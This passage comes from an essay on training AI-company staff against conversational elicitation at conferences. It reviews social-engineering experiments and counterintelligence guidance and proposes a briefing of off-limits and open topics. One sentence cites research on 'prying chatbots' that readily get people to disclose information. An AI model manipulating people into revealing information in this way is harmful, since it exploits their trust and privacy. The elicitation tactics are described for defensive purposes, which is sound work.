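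OpenAI replied that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* reported that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but that it was unclear whether the agency had opened an investigation. No public ruling is known, so the claim that the agreements were illegal remains an allegation.

California has since passed a law specifically for AI companies, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The Act bars developers of the most advanced models from stopping or punishing employees who make certain reports, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public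 from a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has the power to address the problem.

The list doesn't include journalists or outside testers such as METR, the non-profit at the centre of OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak. It also doesn't include a sympathetic stranger at a party, however serious the danger she describes.

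## Does awareness training reduce disclosure?

No published trial seems to have measured whether training engineers to recognise elicitors makes them disclose less. The closest evidence comes from research on social engineering, or manipulating people into giving a stranger access or information. In most of these experiments, the stranger openly asks for something, such as a key, while an elicitor may never ask for anything.

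### Keys and phone calls

Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015), in *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, had 31 strangers visit 118 university employees and ask for their office keys. The researchers had first told some of the employees, chosen at random, about the dangers of social engineering, how to recognise it and what to do about it. Of these employees, 37% handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the others. Half of the strangers also tried to persuade people by using authority, which made no difference.

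That is a large reduction, but with only 118 people, the true figure could plausibly be between about 8 and 43 percentage points. More than a third of the people who had learned about this kind of trick still fell for it.

The same group then tested how long the effect of a warning lasts. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, four students phoned 48 researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, from doctoral candidates to associate professors, all on the same Monday. The callers said that the researcher's computer was sending out spam and that they had already helped three other people with it that morning. They then asked the researcher to download a program from an unfamiliar website and run it.

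One or two weeks earlier, some departments had received a leaflet by email explaining how scammers operate, how to detect them and what to do. Secretaries also gave out card holders with the words "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

| When people received the leaflet | Ran the program | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never, or did not remember it | 12 of 26 | 46% |
| One week before the call | 1 of 11 | 9% |
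| Two weeks before the call | 6 of 11 | 55% |

Bullée and colleagues concluded that such campaigns help only in the short term. They may be right, but the change between the first week and the second comes from five people. The researchers found both this difference and the one between the one-week group and the controls statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives a *p*-value of about 0.06 for each, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

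The first row of the table also mixes people who received the leaflet with people who did not, because the researchers counted anyone who could not remember it as a control. The leaflet went to two-thirds of the people they might have called, which would be about 32 of the 48, but only 22 remembered it. So roughly ten of the 26 controls had probably received the leaflet and forgotten it. If those ten ran the program as often as the other controls, about 36% of everyone who received the leaflet fell for the call, and the overall benefit to an employer would be much smaller than the one-week result suggests.

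Bullée reports results from larger groups in his doctoral thesis, *Experimental social engineering*. Strangers visited 162 employees in their offices, and 59% of the untrained employees and 37% of the trained ones gave up their keys. Among 92 people who received the phone call, 40% of the untrained and 17% of the trained ran the program. In a later summary, CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, he writes that the improvement disappeared in both experiments when more time passed between the training and the attack.

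These results probably overstate how well training protects against elicitation. "Verify all requests" is good advice when a stranger on the phone asks someone to run a program, but the man at the party who complained about his mathematics data made no request, so the engineer would have had nothing to verify.

### The shoppers who ignored a warning

*Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks* (Junger, Montoya and Overink, 2017) reports a more discouraging result from asking people for information instead of a key. The researchers questioned visitors to the shopping district of a medium-sized Dutch town. They asked for an email address, nine of the 18 digits of a bank account number and, from those who shopped online, what they had last bought and where. Some people first answered questions meant to remind them of the dangers of social engineering (the priming),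 and some received a warning not to disclose personal information.

Overall, 79% of the shoppers gave an email address and 44% gave the bank digits. About nine in ten online shoppers named a product and the shop. Neither the priming nor the warning reduced these shares, and the warning may have increased them.

Forgetting can't explain this, because the shoppers received the warning during the same encounter. The results may differ from those of the key experiment because of what people learned. The university employees learned how an attack works and how to respond to it. A warning not to disclose personal information leaves people to judge whether a particular question asks for it.

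Many of the shoppers may have decided that the information wasn't sensitive. People know what an office key opens, but they type their email addresses into websites every week, and half an account number may seem useless to a thief. Junger and colleagues concluded that people need to learn which information is sensitive. An engineer could likewise agree completely with a warning not to reveal company secrets and still tell a stranger "six on the maths", because she thinks of it as a correction rather than a secret.

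The shoppers were also giving away information that was theirs to share, whereas the university's keys gave access to somebody else's building. A warning might make the person who gives it seem responsible and therefore safe to talk to, which would explain an increase in disclosure, but this is only a guess.

### What did the better programmes have in common?

*How effective are social engineering interventions?* (Bullée and Junger, 2020) combined 19 experimental studies with a total of 23,146 participants. Some interventions were highly effective and others had no effect. Intensive training worked better than light training, and narrowly focused training worked better than training that covered many threats.

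This fits the smaller experiments, since a leaflet about one kind of trick is narrower than a general warning. But studies of intensive programmes may also have differed from studies of light ones in other ways, such as who was trained or how soon they were tested. A fair comparison would assign people at random to a long course or a short one on the same subject.

*Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time* (Derksen, 2022), a follow-up thesis covering studies from 2015 to 2021, found an average effect of half a standard deviation. By a common conversion, this would reduce a 50% disclosure rate to about 29%. The fall from 62.5% to 37% in the key experiment is slightly larger.

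However, the average is a poor predictor of how well training works against elicitation. The most effective programmes in Derksen's analysis taught people to recognise fraudulent web addresses, a very narrow skill. Anyone can learn to check how a false address differs from the real one, but an elicitor may ask exactly the same question as a student.

A narrow course could teach engineers to notice when anyone brings up one of a few subjects, such as unpublished details of the training data, rather than to identify elicitors. The studies of social engineering give some reason to expect this to work better than a course covering 21 techniques, but nobody appears to have compared the two.

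### How fast does it wear off?

Estimates of how long the effect of training lasts range from two weeks, in the phone experiment, to about half a year, in research on phishing. In the phishing research, Reinheimer and colleagues found that people still did significantly better four months after an awareness programme than they had before it, but no longer did after six months. *Phishing awareness and education*, by Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, examined when between those two points to remind people.

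These two estimates don't necessarily conflict. People may remember more from an awareness programme than from a leaflet that takes a few minutes to read. The studies also used different tests. People taking a phishing test know that some of the emails are fake and can look at each one for as long as they like. The test at Twente was more like a conversation at a party. A friendly person phoned researchers in the middle of a working day and had an answer ready for their doubts.

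In Derksen's analysis, effects were smaller at longer delays, but the trend was not statistically significant, so it could be chance. Awareness training plausibly still fades, because other skills do. Bullée and colleagues cite studies in which nurses' knowledge of resuscitation and medical students' ability to perform it both declined noticeably within ten weeks. Unlike a nurse whose patient's heart has stopped, someone targeted for elicitation may not realize that they need to use their training.

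Everyone in the phone experiment's two-week group remembered receiving the leaflet and said they had read it, but more than half still ran the program. Bullée and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the leaflet was too abstract to come to mind during a real call and that people thought it applied to somebody else. If the leaflet was too abstract, an annual reminder with the same wording would do little good. In the CREST article, Bullée advises repeating training regularly but varying it, because he thinks that repeating the same message is ineffective and might even backfire.

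By any of these estimates, an engineer who took her company's course in January would have lost most of its benefit by the time she attended NeurIPS in December. Taking the same course in late November might still help her, although there is little evidence for choosing a particular week.

### Finding out that it works on you

Dutch academics are confident that they would resist social engineering. According to CREST, only 3% of survey respondents said they would give a stranger their office key, and none said they would install software for an unknown caller. In the experiments, 59% of untrained employees handed over their key and 40% installed the software. The survey and the experiments involved different people, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

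People who believe they are immune have little reason to pay attention to training. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues studied this problem in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002) by teaching students to distinguish advertisements that rely on a genuine authority from those that rely on a false one, such as someone with no expertise in the product. After the lesson, students found the deceptive advertisements less persuasive and the honest ones more persuasive. In a second experiment, the lesson still affected students' judgments after time had passed, outside the laboratory and with advertisements they had not seen before.

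The third experiment addressed students' belief that they could not be fooled. Some students first gave their opinion of a deceptive advertisement. The researchers then pointed out that anyone who had found it even slightly convincing had been fooled. These students later resisted deceptive advertisements best. Simply telling students that they were vulnerable was less effective.

One argument for role-play over lectures is that it can show an engineer her own susceptibility. If she hears in a lecture that specialists love to correct mistakes, she can agree that her colleagues do. If she has just corrected one herself, and her partner in the exercise reads back what he learned from it, she has to recognize that she does it too. The read-back is necessary because people in the Scharff experiments who had talked to a skilled interviewer tended to underestimate how much they had revealed. Without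 it, she might finish the exercise thinking she had given away little.

The argument extrapolates a long way from advertisements to conversation. Sagarin's students judged printed pages, which put no social pressure on them to answer. They also judged whether something had persuaded them, but an engineer can disclose a training method without being persuaded of anything. No experiment appears to have compared role-play with lectures by measuring what people later told a stranger.

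A Dutch thesis came fairly close, and its results give reason for caution. In *Weaponize personnel against social engineering attacks via gamified active inoculation* (Kok, 2021), members of the Dutch armed forces played a computer game in which they took the role of a social engineer. The game was based on inoculation, the idea that a small dose of a manipulative technique teaches people to resist a larger one. It also used the techniques on the players. In one part, players answer what looks like a paid survey by the national statistics office, which starts by offering 20 cents for their name and ends by offering one euro for the password to their work email. Players then learn that there is no money and see a list of what they were willing to sell.

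So the players practised and saw how they had behaved, which is roughly in line with Sagarin's findings. Kok compared three groups before and after, and found no evidence that the game had made anyone more resistant to social engineering. The in-game data looked more encouraging, and an employer who saw only those scores would have thought the game a success. Both results could be right if players got better only at the game. The study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups might have differed from the start, and it doesn't prove that games like this fail.

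Role-play with an actor is expensive, but a chatbot could now play the elicitor at almost no cost. It could try a different approach each evening, then list every new fact the engineer had revealed. Judging by the prying chatbots that Zhan and colleagues tested, it should easily get people to talk. No trial published through 2026 seems to have tested whether practice with a chatbot makes people say less to a human stranger. The engineer would also have to practise with invented secrets to avoid giving the chatbot real ones.

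### What completion rates leave out

Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, American researchers who apply for federal research grants must certify that they have completed research-security training within the past year. A university can therefore report that all its applicants have finished the course. But no public evaluation seems to have tested whether people who finish these courses reveal less in conversation. AI companies that run their own courses can also report completion rates, which are legally useful to them even if the courses don't change what employees disclose.

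People can complete training and still not follow it. In the phone experiment, all 22 people in the two leaflet groups remembered the material, so their completion rate was in effect 100%, but seven of them still ran the program.

A quiz at the end of a course is a little better, because it tests whether people understood. But an engineer who can explain bracketing on a quiz may still fail to notice it over dinner, when nothing prompts her to look for it. Asking people afterwards what they would do is no better, judging by the 3% of academics who expected to give up their keys. Reports of suspicious conversations are closer to real behaviour, but an increase after a course could mean either that engineers have become more observant or that they have started to report ordinary curiosity.

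The experiments at least measured things that people did, such as giving up a key, running a program or writing down half a bank account number. To measure the equivalent for elicitation, a company would need to know which facts its engineers could reveal and what they said. The test suggested earlier, in which engineers protect a few harmless invented facts at a real conference, could do this if the company trained a random half of them beforehand.

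Such a trial would have to be larger than most of the experiments so far. If half of the untrained engineers disclosed at least one invented fact, the trial would need about 80 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 29%, the average effect in Derksen's analysis. It would need about 385 in each group if training reduced the share only to 40%. A large AI company could run the smaller trial, and several companies together might be able to run the larger one.

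The same trial could also test whether training makes engineers less open in legitimate conversations, which no published study appears to have measured. The key and phone experiments counted how often people refused an impostor, so a person who refused everyone would have had a perfect score. Sagarin's first experiment was better designed in this respect because it also measured responses to honest advertisements. In an elicitation trial, some of the strangers at the conference would need to be real doctoral students with questions about the engineers' published papers. Good training would leave the engineers' answers to these students as long and useful as before.

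The harm from training would be harder to detect than the benefit. If 90% of untrained engineers answered a student's harmless question and only 85% of trained ones did, the trial would need about 680 engineers in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. A trial just large enough to show that training works could therefore easily miss the harm. That harm could still add up, because honest strangers are much more common than elicitors. If one stranger in 200 is an elicitor, as in the made-up figure used earlier, an engineer who becomes a little quieter with everybody does so in 199 innocent conversations for each one with an elicitor.

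## What should a briefing for AI staff teach?

A briefing on what not to say is easier for engineers to follow than one on whom to suspect. An engineer who has decided not to discuss training data only has to notice when somebody brings it up, rather than judge whether every stranger she meets is an elicitor.

### What does official guidance recommend?

The FBI's brochure tells readers to know what they should not share and to be suspicious of people who ask for it, then lists polite ways to avoid answering. Readers can point to public sources, change the subject, ask "Why do you ask?", give a vague answer, claim not to know, say that the security office would have to approve the discussion, or say that they can't discuss the matter. DCSA recommends similar replies.

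Some of these deflections suit an AI conference better than others. Pointing to a published paper helps an honest student and gives an elicitor nothing new. "I can't discuss that" also works if the engineer says it every time the subject comes up. "I don't know" is a lie if she ran the experiment. "Why do you ask?" can sound accusatory to a student, and an elicitor will have an answer ready. A vague answer is risky because she has to invent it on the spot, and even "a fair amount" reveals that the amount isn't zero.

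*Safeguarding Academia*, an August 2025 bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, advises academics going to conferences to be clear about which research areas they should not discuss. Britain's Trusted Research guidance gives similar advice. This is a good start, but academics still have to work out which areas those are.

The bulletin is less helpful on whom to suspect. Its signs of elicitation include a contact who asks for information outside the scope of a contract, one who wants to move the conversation off official channels, and an acquaintance with unusual interest in someone's work. But most people presenting a poster hope for unusual interest in their work. NCSC also lists unsolicited requests for peer reviews and invitations to speak abroad, which academics routinely receive.

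Shorter guides leave out even more. A one-page companion to the bulletin from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, tells researchers to "avoid oversharing at conferences" but doesn't explain what counts as oversharing. The SECURE Center sensibly asks travellers to be wary of their own wish to help and of people who probe for unpublished details. But it also tells them not to enter into any collaboration with anyone, even verbally. Taken literally, that would stop two researchers from agreeing in conversation to write a paper together.

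### How strict could a company be?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out security measures at five levels, each meant to stop a stronger adversary and each including the levels below it. These are the main measures that affect what staff say and where they go:

| Level | Adversary | Measures for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Security training; sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
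| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Sensitivity labels; codewords for separate groups of secrets; training on what may pass between them |
| 4 | Most operations by leading states | Approval for travel; review of papers, blog posts and social media |
| 5 | The highest-priority state operations | No talk about insights outside approved secure areas; tighter travel limits; possibly housing on site |

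Level 2 training is meant to make researchers generally aware that adversaries may want their secrets. General warnings did not stop the Dutch shoppers who gave away their bank account digits. Level 3 training is more promising because it covers which information may go where.

In the levels proposed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the confidentiality agreements at level 1 already forbid an engineer from revealing secrets at a party, but an explicit rule about personal conversations appears only at level 5. The levels are meant for comparing protections, not as a checklist, so a company could reasonably adopt this cheap measure without the shielded rooms and staff housing that also appear at level 5.

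### What do AI companies tell their staff?

Most public knowledge of the companies' briefings is second-hand, including the advice about strangers and hotel bars that IANS reported. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's briefings cover old Russian attempts to seduce American diplomats, in which women arrived at hotel rooms with champagne. It also says that staff at leading AI companies have to use privacy screens on public transport and wipe their whiteboards. The article and Reuters give different surnames and ages for the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder, so the article's details need some caution.

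The German news agency dpa-AFX also reports that OpenAI warns its staff about seduction. But it cites a newspaper report, possibly the same one, so this may not be independent confirmation.

Other reports are mainly about buildings and computers. According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to visit its Superintelligence Lab. For each company, the newspaper relied on an unnamed person familiar with its plans. Anthropic told the newspaper on the record that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors insider risk. OpenAI said only that it takes protecting its technology, data and people seriously.

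None of these reports mentions a list of subjects that staff should avoid or a list of subjects they may discuss. The companies may have such lists and see no reason to show them to journalists. They do have people who could write them. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures from the data company Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic has hired 33 people for counterintelligence work this year and OpenAI has hired 22.

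### Why are most suspicions wrong?

Suppose that one conversation in 500 at AI events is elicitation. After training, staff flag 80% of those conversations as suspicious, along with 10% of innocent ones. All these figures are invented, and the training is probably better than any that exists. In 10,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Elicitation | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 998 | 1,014 |
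| Not flagged | 4 | 8,982 | 8,986 |

Only 16 of the 1,014 flags, about 1.6%, would be right. Staff would be cold to 998 innocent people and still talk freely to four elicitors. For half the flags to be right, staff would have to flag only about one in 620 innocent conversations while still catching 80% of the elicitors.

A flag raises the estimated probability of elicitation about eightfold. That could help a security team that collects hundreds of flags and looks for recurring names. It is little help to an engineer in the middle of a conversation, because the person she is talking to is still almost certainly harmless.

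Staff who refuse to discuss a few subjects with anybody don't have to work out who the elicitors are. This rule protects the company in the four conversations that nobody flagged, and when a rival's engineer asks an honest question and later uses the answer. But if those subjects come up in one innocent conversation in 20, 499 people will miss an answer they wanted. They can still have the rest of the conversation, whereas the 998 people under suspicion may lose all of it.

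### Suspicion by nationality

According to NCSC, no country has targeted Western research as aggressively as China. Some engineers may conclude that they should simply be careful around Chinese researchers.

This would work poorly. Suppose a quarter of the innocent conversations are with people from one country, and elicitors are twice as likely to come from it. An engineer who suspected everyone from that country would be suspicious in 2,495 innocent conversations and ten with elicitors. She would be right about once in 250 times, far less often than the trained staff in the first example, and she would miss the other ten elicitors.

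Real elicitors can also hide whom they work for. NCSC describes a Russian intelligence operative who posed as a Brazilian graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, and a South Korean consulting firm that was a front for China's army. The firms that offered American defence contractors paid consultations about sensitive technology were based in Britain, Germany and the United States as well as in China and Russia. Victor Rocha, a US ambassador, secretly worked for Cuba for more than four decades.

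Suspecting people because of their nationality is also unfair to the thousands of researchers who have done nothing wrong. NCSC stresses that it is concerned about China's government and intelligence services, not Chinese people or Chinese Americans, who are often their victims. Yet the ODNI page lists unsolicited contacts, "especially from foreign entities", as a warning sign. Nearly everyone at an international conference is foreign to somebody, including the American engineers in Sydney this month.

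An AI company that taught this kind of suspicion would also cast it on many of its own engineers, and the fear that followed the China Initiative suggests that some of them would withdraw. Other staff might relax too much around someone friendly from an American competitor.

### What can conduct tell an engineer?

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets. Ma reports that his warning signs include persistent questions about sensitive matters, a relationship that moves unusually quickly, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets. He was talking about executives, but engineers could watch for the same signs.

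Persistence after a polite refusal is a better clue than nationality because it concerns what the person does. Suppose half of elicitors ask a third time after two refusals, but only one in 200 innocent people does. In the same 10,000 conversations, ten elicitors and about 50 innocent people would ask again, so one in six of the persistent people would be an elicitor. The other five might be drunk, tactless or very keen on the subject. An engineer who meets someone this persistent should mention it at work the next day, but persistence alone is not a good reason to accuse anybody.

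An engineer can notice that someone keeps pressing her after a refusal only if she has already refused to answer, so she first needs to know what to refuse. A careful elicitor may also give up after one refusal and try a colleague. Neither engineer would notice anything odd unless they told each other about the conversations.

### A briefing that fits on one page

A briefing should be short enough for an engineer to remember at a noisy evening event, so a list of five off-limits subjects is probably enough. It should teach staff not to discuss anything the company hasn't published about those subjects, and give examples of how a leak might sound.

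| Closed subject | What a leak sounds like |
|---|---|
| What we train on | "We bought a lot of chemistry" |
| How we train | "Yes, we use that trick too" |
| How our experiments turned out | "Don't bother, we tried it" |
| Size, chips and cost | "Bigger than that" |
| Dates of training runs and launches | "Ask me again in April" |

The examples in a briefing matter more than its headings. Most engineers know that experimental results can be secret, but when a student is about to waste a summer on something that failed, telling them "Don't bother, we tried it" feels like a kindness rather than a disclosure.

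The rule has to cover all of the company's work, because engineers may know about projects they have never worked on. Unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne said this was possible at OpenAI.

The list of open subjects should be longer, so that staff can see how much they may still talk about:

- anything the company has published, including its mistakes
- other people's published papers
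- textbook methods and mathematics
- public software, and how to get it working
- how to design a fair experiment
- the other person's project
- the engineer's own published research from before she joined
- which unsolved problems matter most
- the risks of AI and what governments should do about them
- careers, pay and working conditions

Staff may discuss anything on neither list. The page should also say that the closed list does not limit legally protected speech, such as complaints about working hours or certain reports of wrongdoing.

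A conversation about published work can drift into confidential work. An engineer who criticises somebody else's paper may be relying on an experiment at her own company. She can ask herself whether a good researcher outside the company could have made the same point using only public work and what the other person has just said. This test can still miss a leak. If she recommends one of ten published fixes because it worked for her team, an outsider could also have suggested it, but her choice gives away the team's result. It is safer to explain how to compare the ten.

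### Someone who can say yes

The lists won't cover some questions, so the page should give the name and number of someone who can clear a subject quickly. That person should be a researcher who understands why a student might need the answer, with a security colleague to consult. An ordinary question should get a reply by the next morning, while the other person is still at the conference.

Time zones can make this harder. The NeurIPS meetings in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris overlap from 9 to 12 December. When it is 9 p.m. in Sydney, it is 2 a.m. in San Francisco and 11 a.m. in Paris. A Californian company with staff at all three sites could ask someone in Paris to be on call for staff at the Sydney parties.

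The engineer should not make the phone call in front of the person who asked. If she came back from it and said no, he would know there was something to hide. She can give herself time by saying "If there's anything I can send you, I will", provided she says it whether or not she has an answer.

The person who clears subjects for discussion will hear about it if a secret gets out, but probably not if a student goes home without help, so "no" is the safe answer for them. The company can correct for this by counting refusals and asking a second researcher to review some of them. It should also share these decisions with other staff so that the next engineer doesn't have to ask.

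### Practising the replies

Staff need only a few replies, in words they would use. If a subject is off limits, an engineer could say, "I don't talk about what we train on. What are you using?" The question moves the conversation to the other person's work. If they ask again, "Same answer, I'm afraid" is enough.

The briefing should also teach staff what to do after they reveal something by mistake. Asking the listener not to repeat it would show him which sentence mattered. It is usually better to carry on as normal and tell the company the next morning, when a lawyer can still decide whether to contact the listener.

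Colleagues can practise in pairs. One gets a card with three invented facts about a model, and the other has five minutes to learn one of them without asking for it directly. The questioner then reads back everything he learned. In the next round, he plays a student with a real question about a published paper and scores his partner on how useful her answer was, so that staying silent isn't the best way to win the exercise.

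A week after a conference, attendees can meet for 15 minutes to share what they learned, then compare which closed subjects came up and whether anyone said too much. Three colleagues may discover, for example, that the same investor offered each of them a different range for the model's size. Staff with security clearances may also have formal reporting duties.

The meeting works only if people can admit a slip without punishment. This conflicts with part of the advice from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose level 3 agreements emphasise the specific consequences of unauthorised disclosure between groups. Threats may deter someone thinking of selling a secret, but they also give an honest engineer a reason to keep quiet about a mistake. A company could promise not to punish accidental slips that staff report within, say, two days, while still penalising deliberate leaks.

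### One conversation, twice

At a party in Sydney, a man tells an engineer that he is finishing a doctorate in Toronto. He says he added exercises written by another model to the training data of his own small model, which then got worse at arithmetic. She has spent a year on the same problem.

"You're keeping too many easy ones," she says. "We get an older model to try each exercise ten times, and we throw out anything it always gets right. That's most of them." He asks whether this still works for large models. "Better, if anything," she says.

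He now knows how her company chooses its exercises, that it discards most of them, and that the method works at a scale he couldn't afford to test. If he really is a student, he may name her in his thesis acknowledgments.

In the second version, he says the same thing, and she answers, "How annoying. I don't talk about what we train on, but I'd like to hear about yours. What did you compare it with?"

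He compared it with the model he had before he added the exercises. She asks whether both trained for the same length of time, and he admits the new one trained for twice as long. "Then you've changed two things," she says. "Train one on the old data for just as long. If that model gets worse too, the exercises aren't the cause."

She also asks how large the drop was, and he says his model used to get 62 questions right out of 100 and now gets 57. She works out that, with so few questions, a difference of five could easily be chance. He then tells her that 11 of the official answers in a well-known public arithmetic test are wrong. Her company publishes its scores on that test, so she asks him to send her the list.

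"But do you filter the exercises at your place?" he asks. "Same answer, I'm afraid," she says. "When's the thesis due?"

He leaves with two ways to improve his experiment, and she will get a list of errors that her team can use. Everything she told him followed from his own description and the ordinary rules of experiments, so if he invented the thesis, he learned only some statistics. Her refusal also reveals nothing, as long as she gives the same answer to every question about her company's unpublished training data, including questions about methods it doesn't use.

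The second conversation still has a drawback. If his exercises really are too easy, he may need months to discover what she could have told him in ten seconds. A company that thinks such help is worth more than the secret can publish the method or let staff discuss it.

### Objections

A briefing should name general topics rather than specific secrets, because a list of secrets is worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise a similar problem with codewords and treat the key that links each codeword to its subject as sensitive. The page can list "what we train on" as a topic to avoid, since every AI company trains on something. "Don't mention that we repeat the maths" would reveal the secret to anyone who found the page. The examples can be invented, and teams can discuss their own most sensitive details in the office. A good test is whether the company could publish the page.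 It might even want to, so that honest people know what not to ask.

General headings also help when the rules go out of date, because a subject such as "how we train" can stay off limits for years while individual methods become public. Staff then need to hear which methods are now public, or they will keep refusing to discuss papers their own company has released. Somebody should check and date the page before each large conference.

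But headings that are too general will silence people, as vague warnings about export rules did in San Diego in 1982. "How our experiments turned out" could seem to cover almost anything an engineer knows. Careful people will say too little, while careless ones go on as before. Examples and the open list reduce this problem, but some doubtful cases will remain, so the company has to decide whether subjects on neither list are open or closed. If they are open, a few secrets that nobody thought to list will get out. Closing them means that every new subject will need permission, and most engineers won't bother to ask. Leaving them open seems better for most staff, though the few people who know the company's most valuable methods could follow a stricter rule.

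Alcohol and friendship make a rehearsed reply harder to use. After three drinks, an engineer may forget it or decide that it sounds pompous. It also sounds pompous when said to an old friend from another company. She can tell close friends once, when sober, that she doesn't discuss training data with anyone, so that she needn't refuse them every time. Colleagues can go to parties together and interrupt each other when a conversation gets too close to secrets. The company can also hold its own events in the afternoon and serve food.

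None of this will work every time, and a briefing can't stop people from working out a model's size from chip counts and a colleague's long hours. For the most important secrets, it is safer to tell fewer people, in line with the need-to-know rule at level 2. The housing and travel limits at level 5 show how much a company would have to control if it trusted no one at social events.

### Measuring both kinds of loss

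A company needs to measure lost exchange as well as leaks, and every available measure has weaknesses.

| What to measure | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets revealed | Staff who have agreed to a test protect invented facts at a real event | They know that a test is coming |
| Rumours leaving the company | Each team uses a different harmless nickname for a project | The nickname may escape by email |
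| Slips | Staff report them at the meeting afterwards | More reports may mean more honesty |
| Help given | Students rate answers about published work | Students may be polite |
| New contacts | Staff count exchanges that continue six months later | Results come slowly |
| Withdrawal | An anonymous survey asks who now avoids events, and why | Frightened people may not answer |
| Permission | The company records how fast it replies and how often it says yes | Some staff never ask |

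The nicknames are a mild version of a level 4 measure, in which a company plants slightly different versions of sensitive documents and watches for them to appear outside the company. False training recipes might mislead the company's own engineers, but a nickname should be harmless.

Suppose a briefing cuts leaks in the 20 elicitation conversations from ten to four, and each leak would have cost the company $100,000. The briefing then saves $600,000, or about $60 for each of the 9,980 innocent conversations. If it reduces the value of the average innocent conversation by more than $60, it does more harm than good. Nobody knows the real figures. But students and other outsiders bear part of the loss from worse conversations, so a company that counts only its own losses will make its staff too quiet.

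The experts RAND consulted had a similar difficulty with the stricter levels. They mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but not on whether it was worth the cost. A company could settle that argument more easily if it decided, before training anyone, how large a drop in the students' ratings would require it to shorten the closed list.
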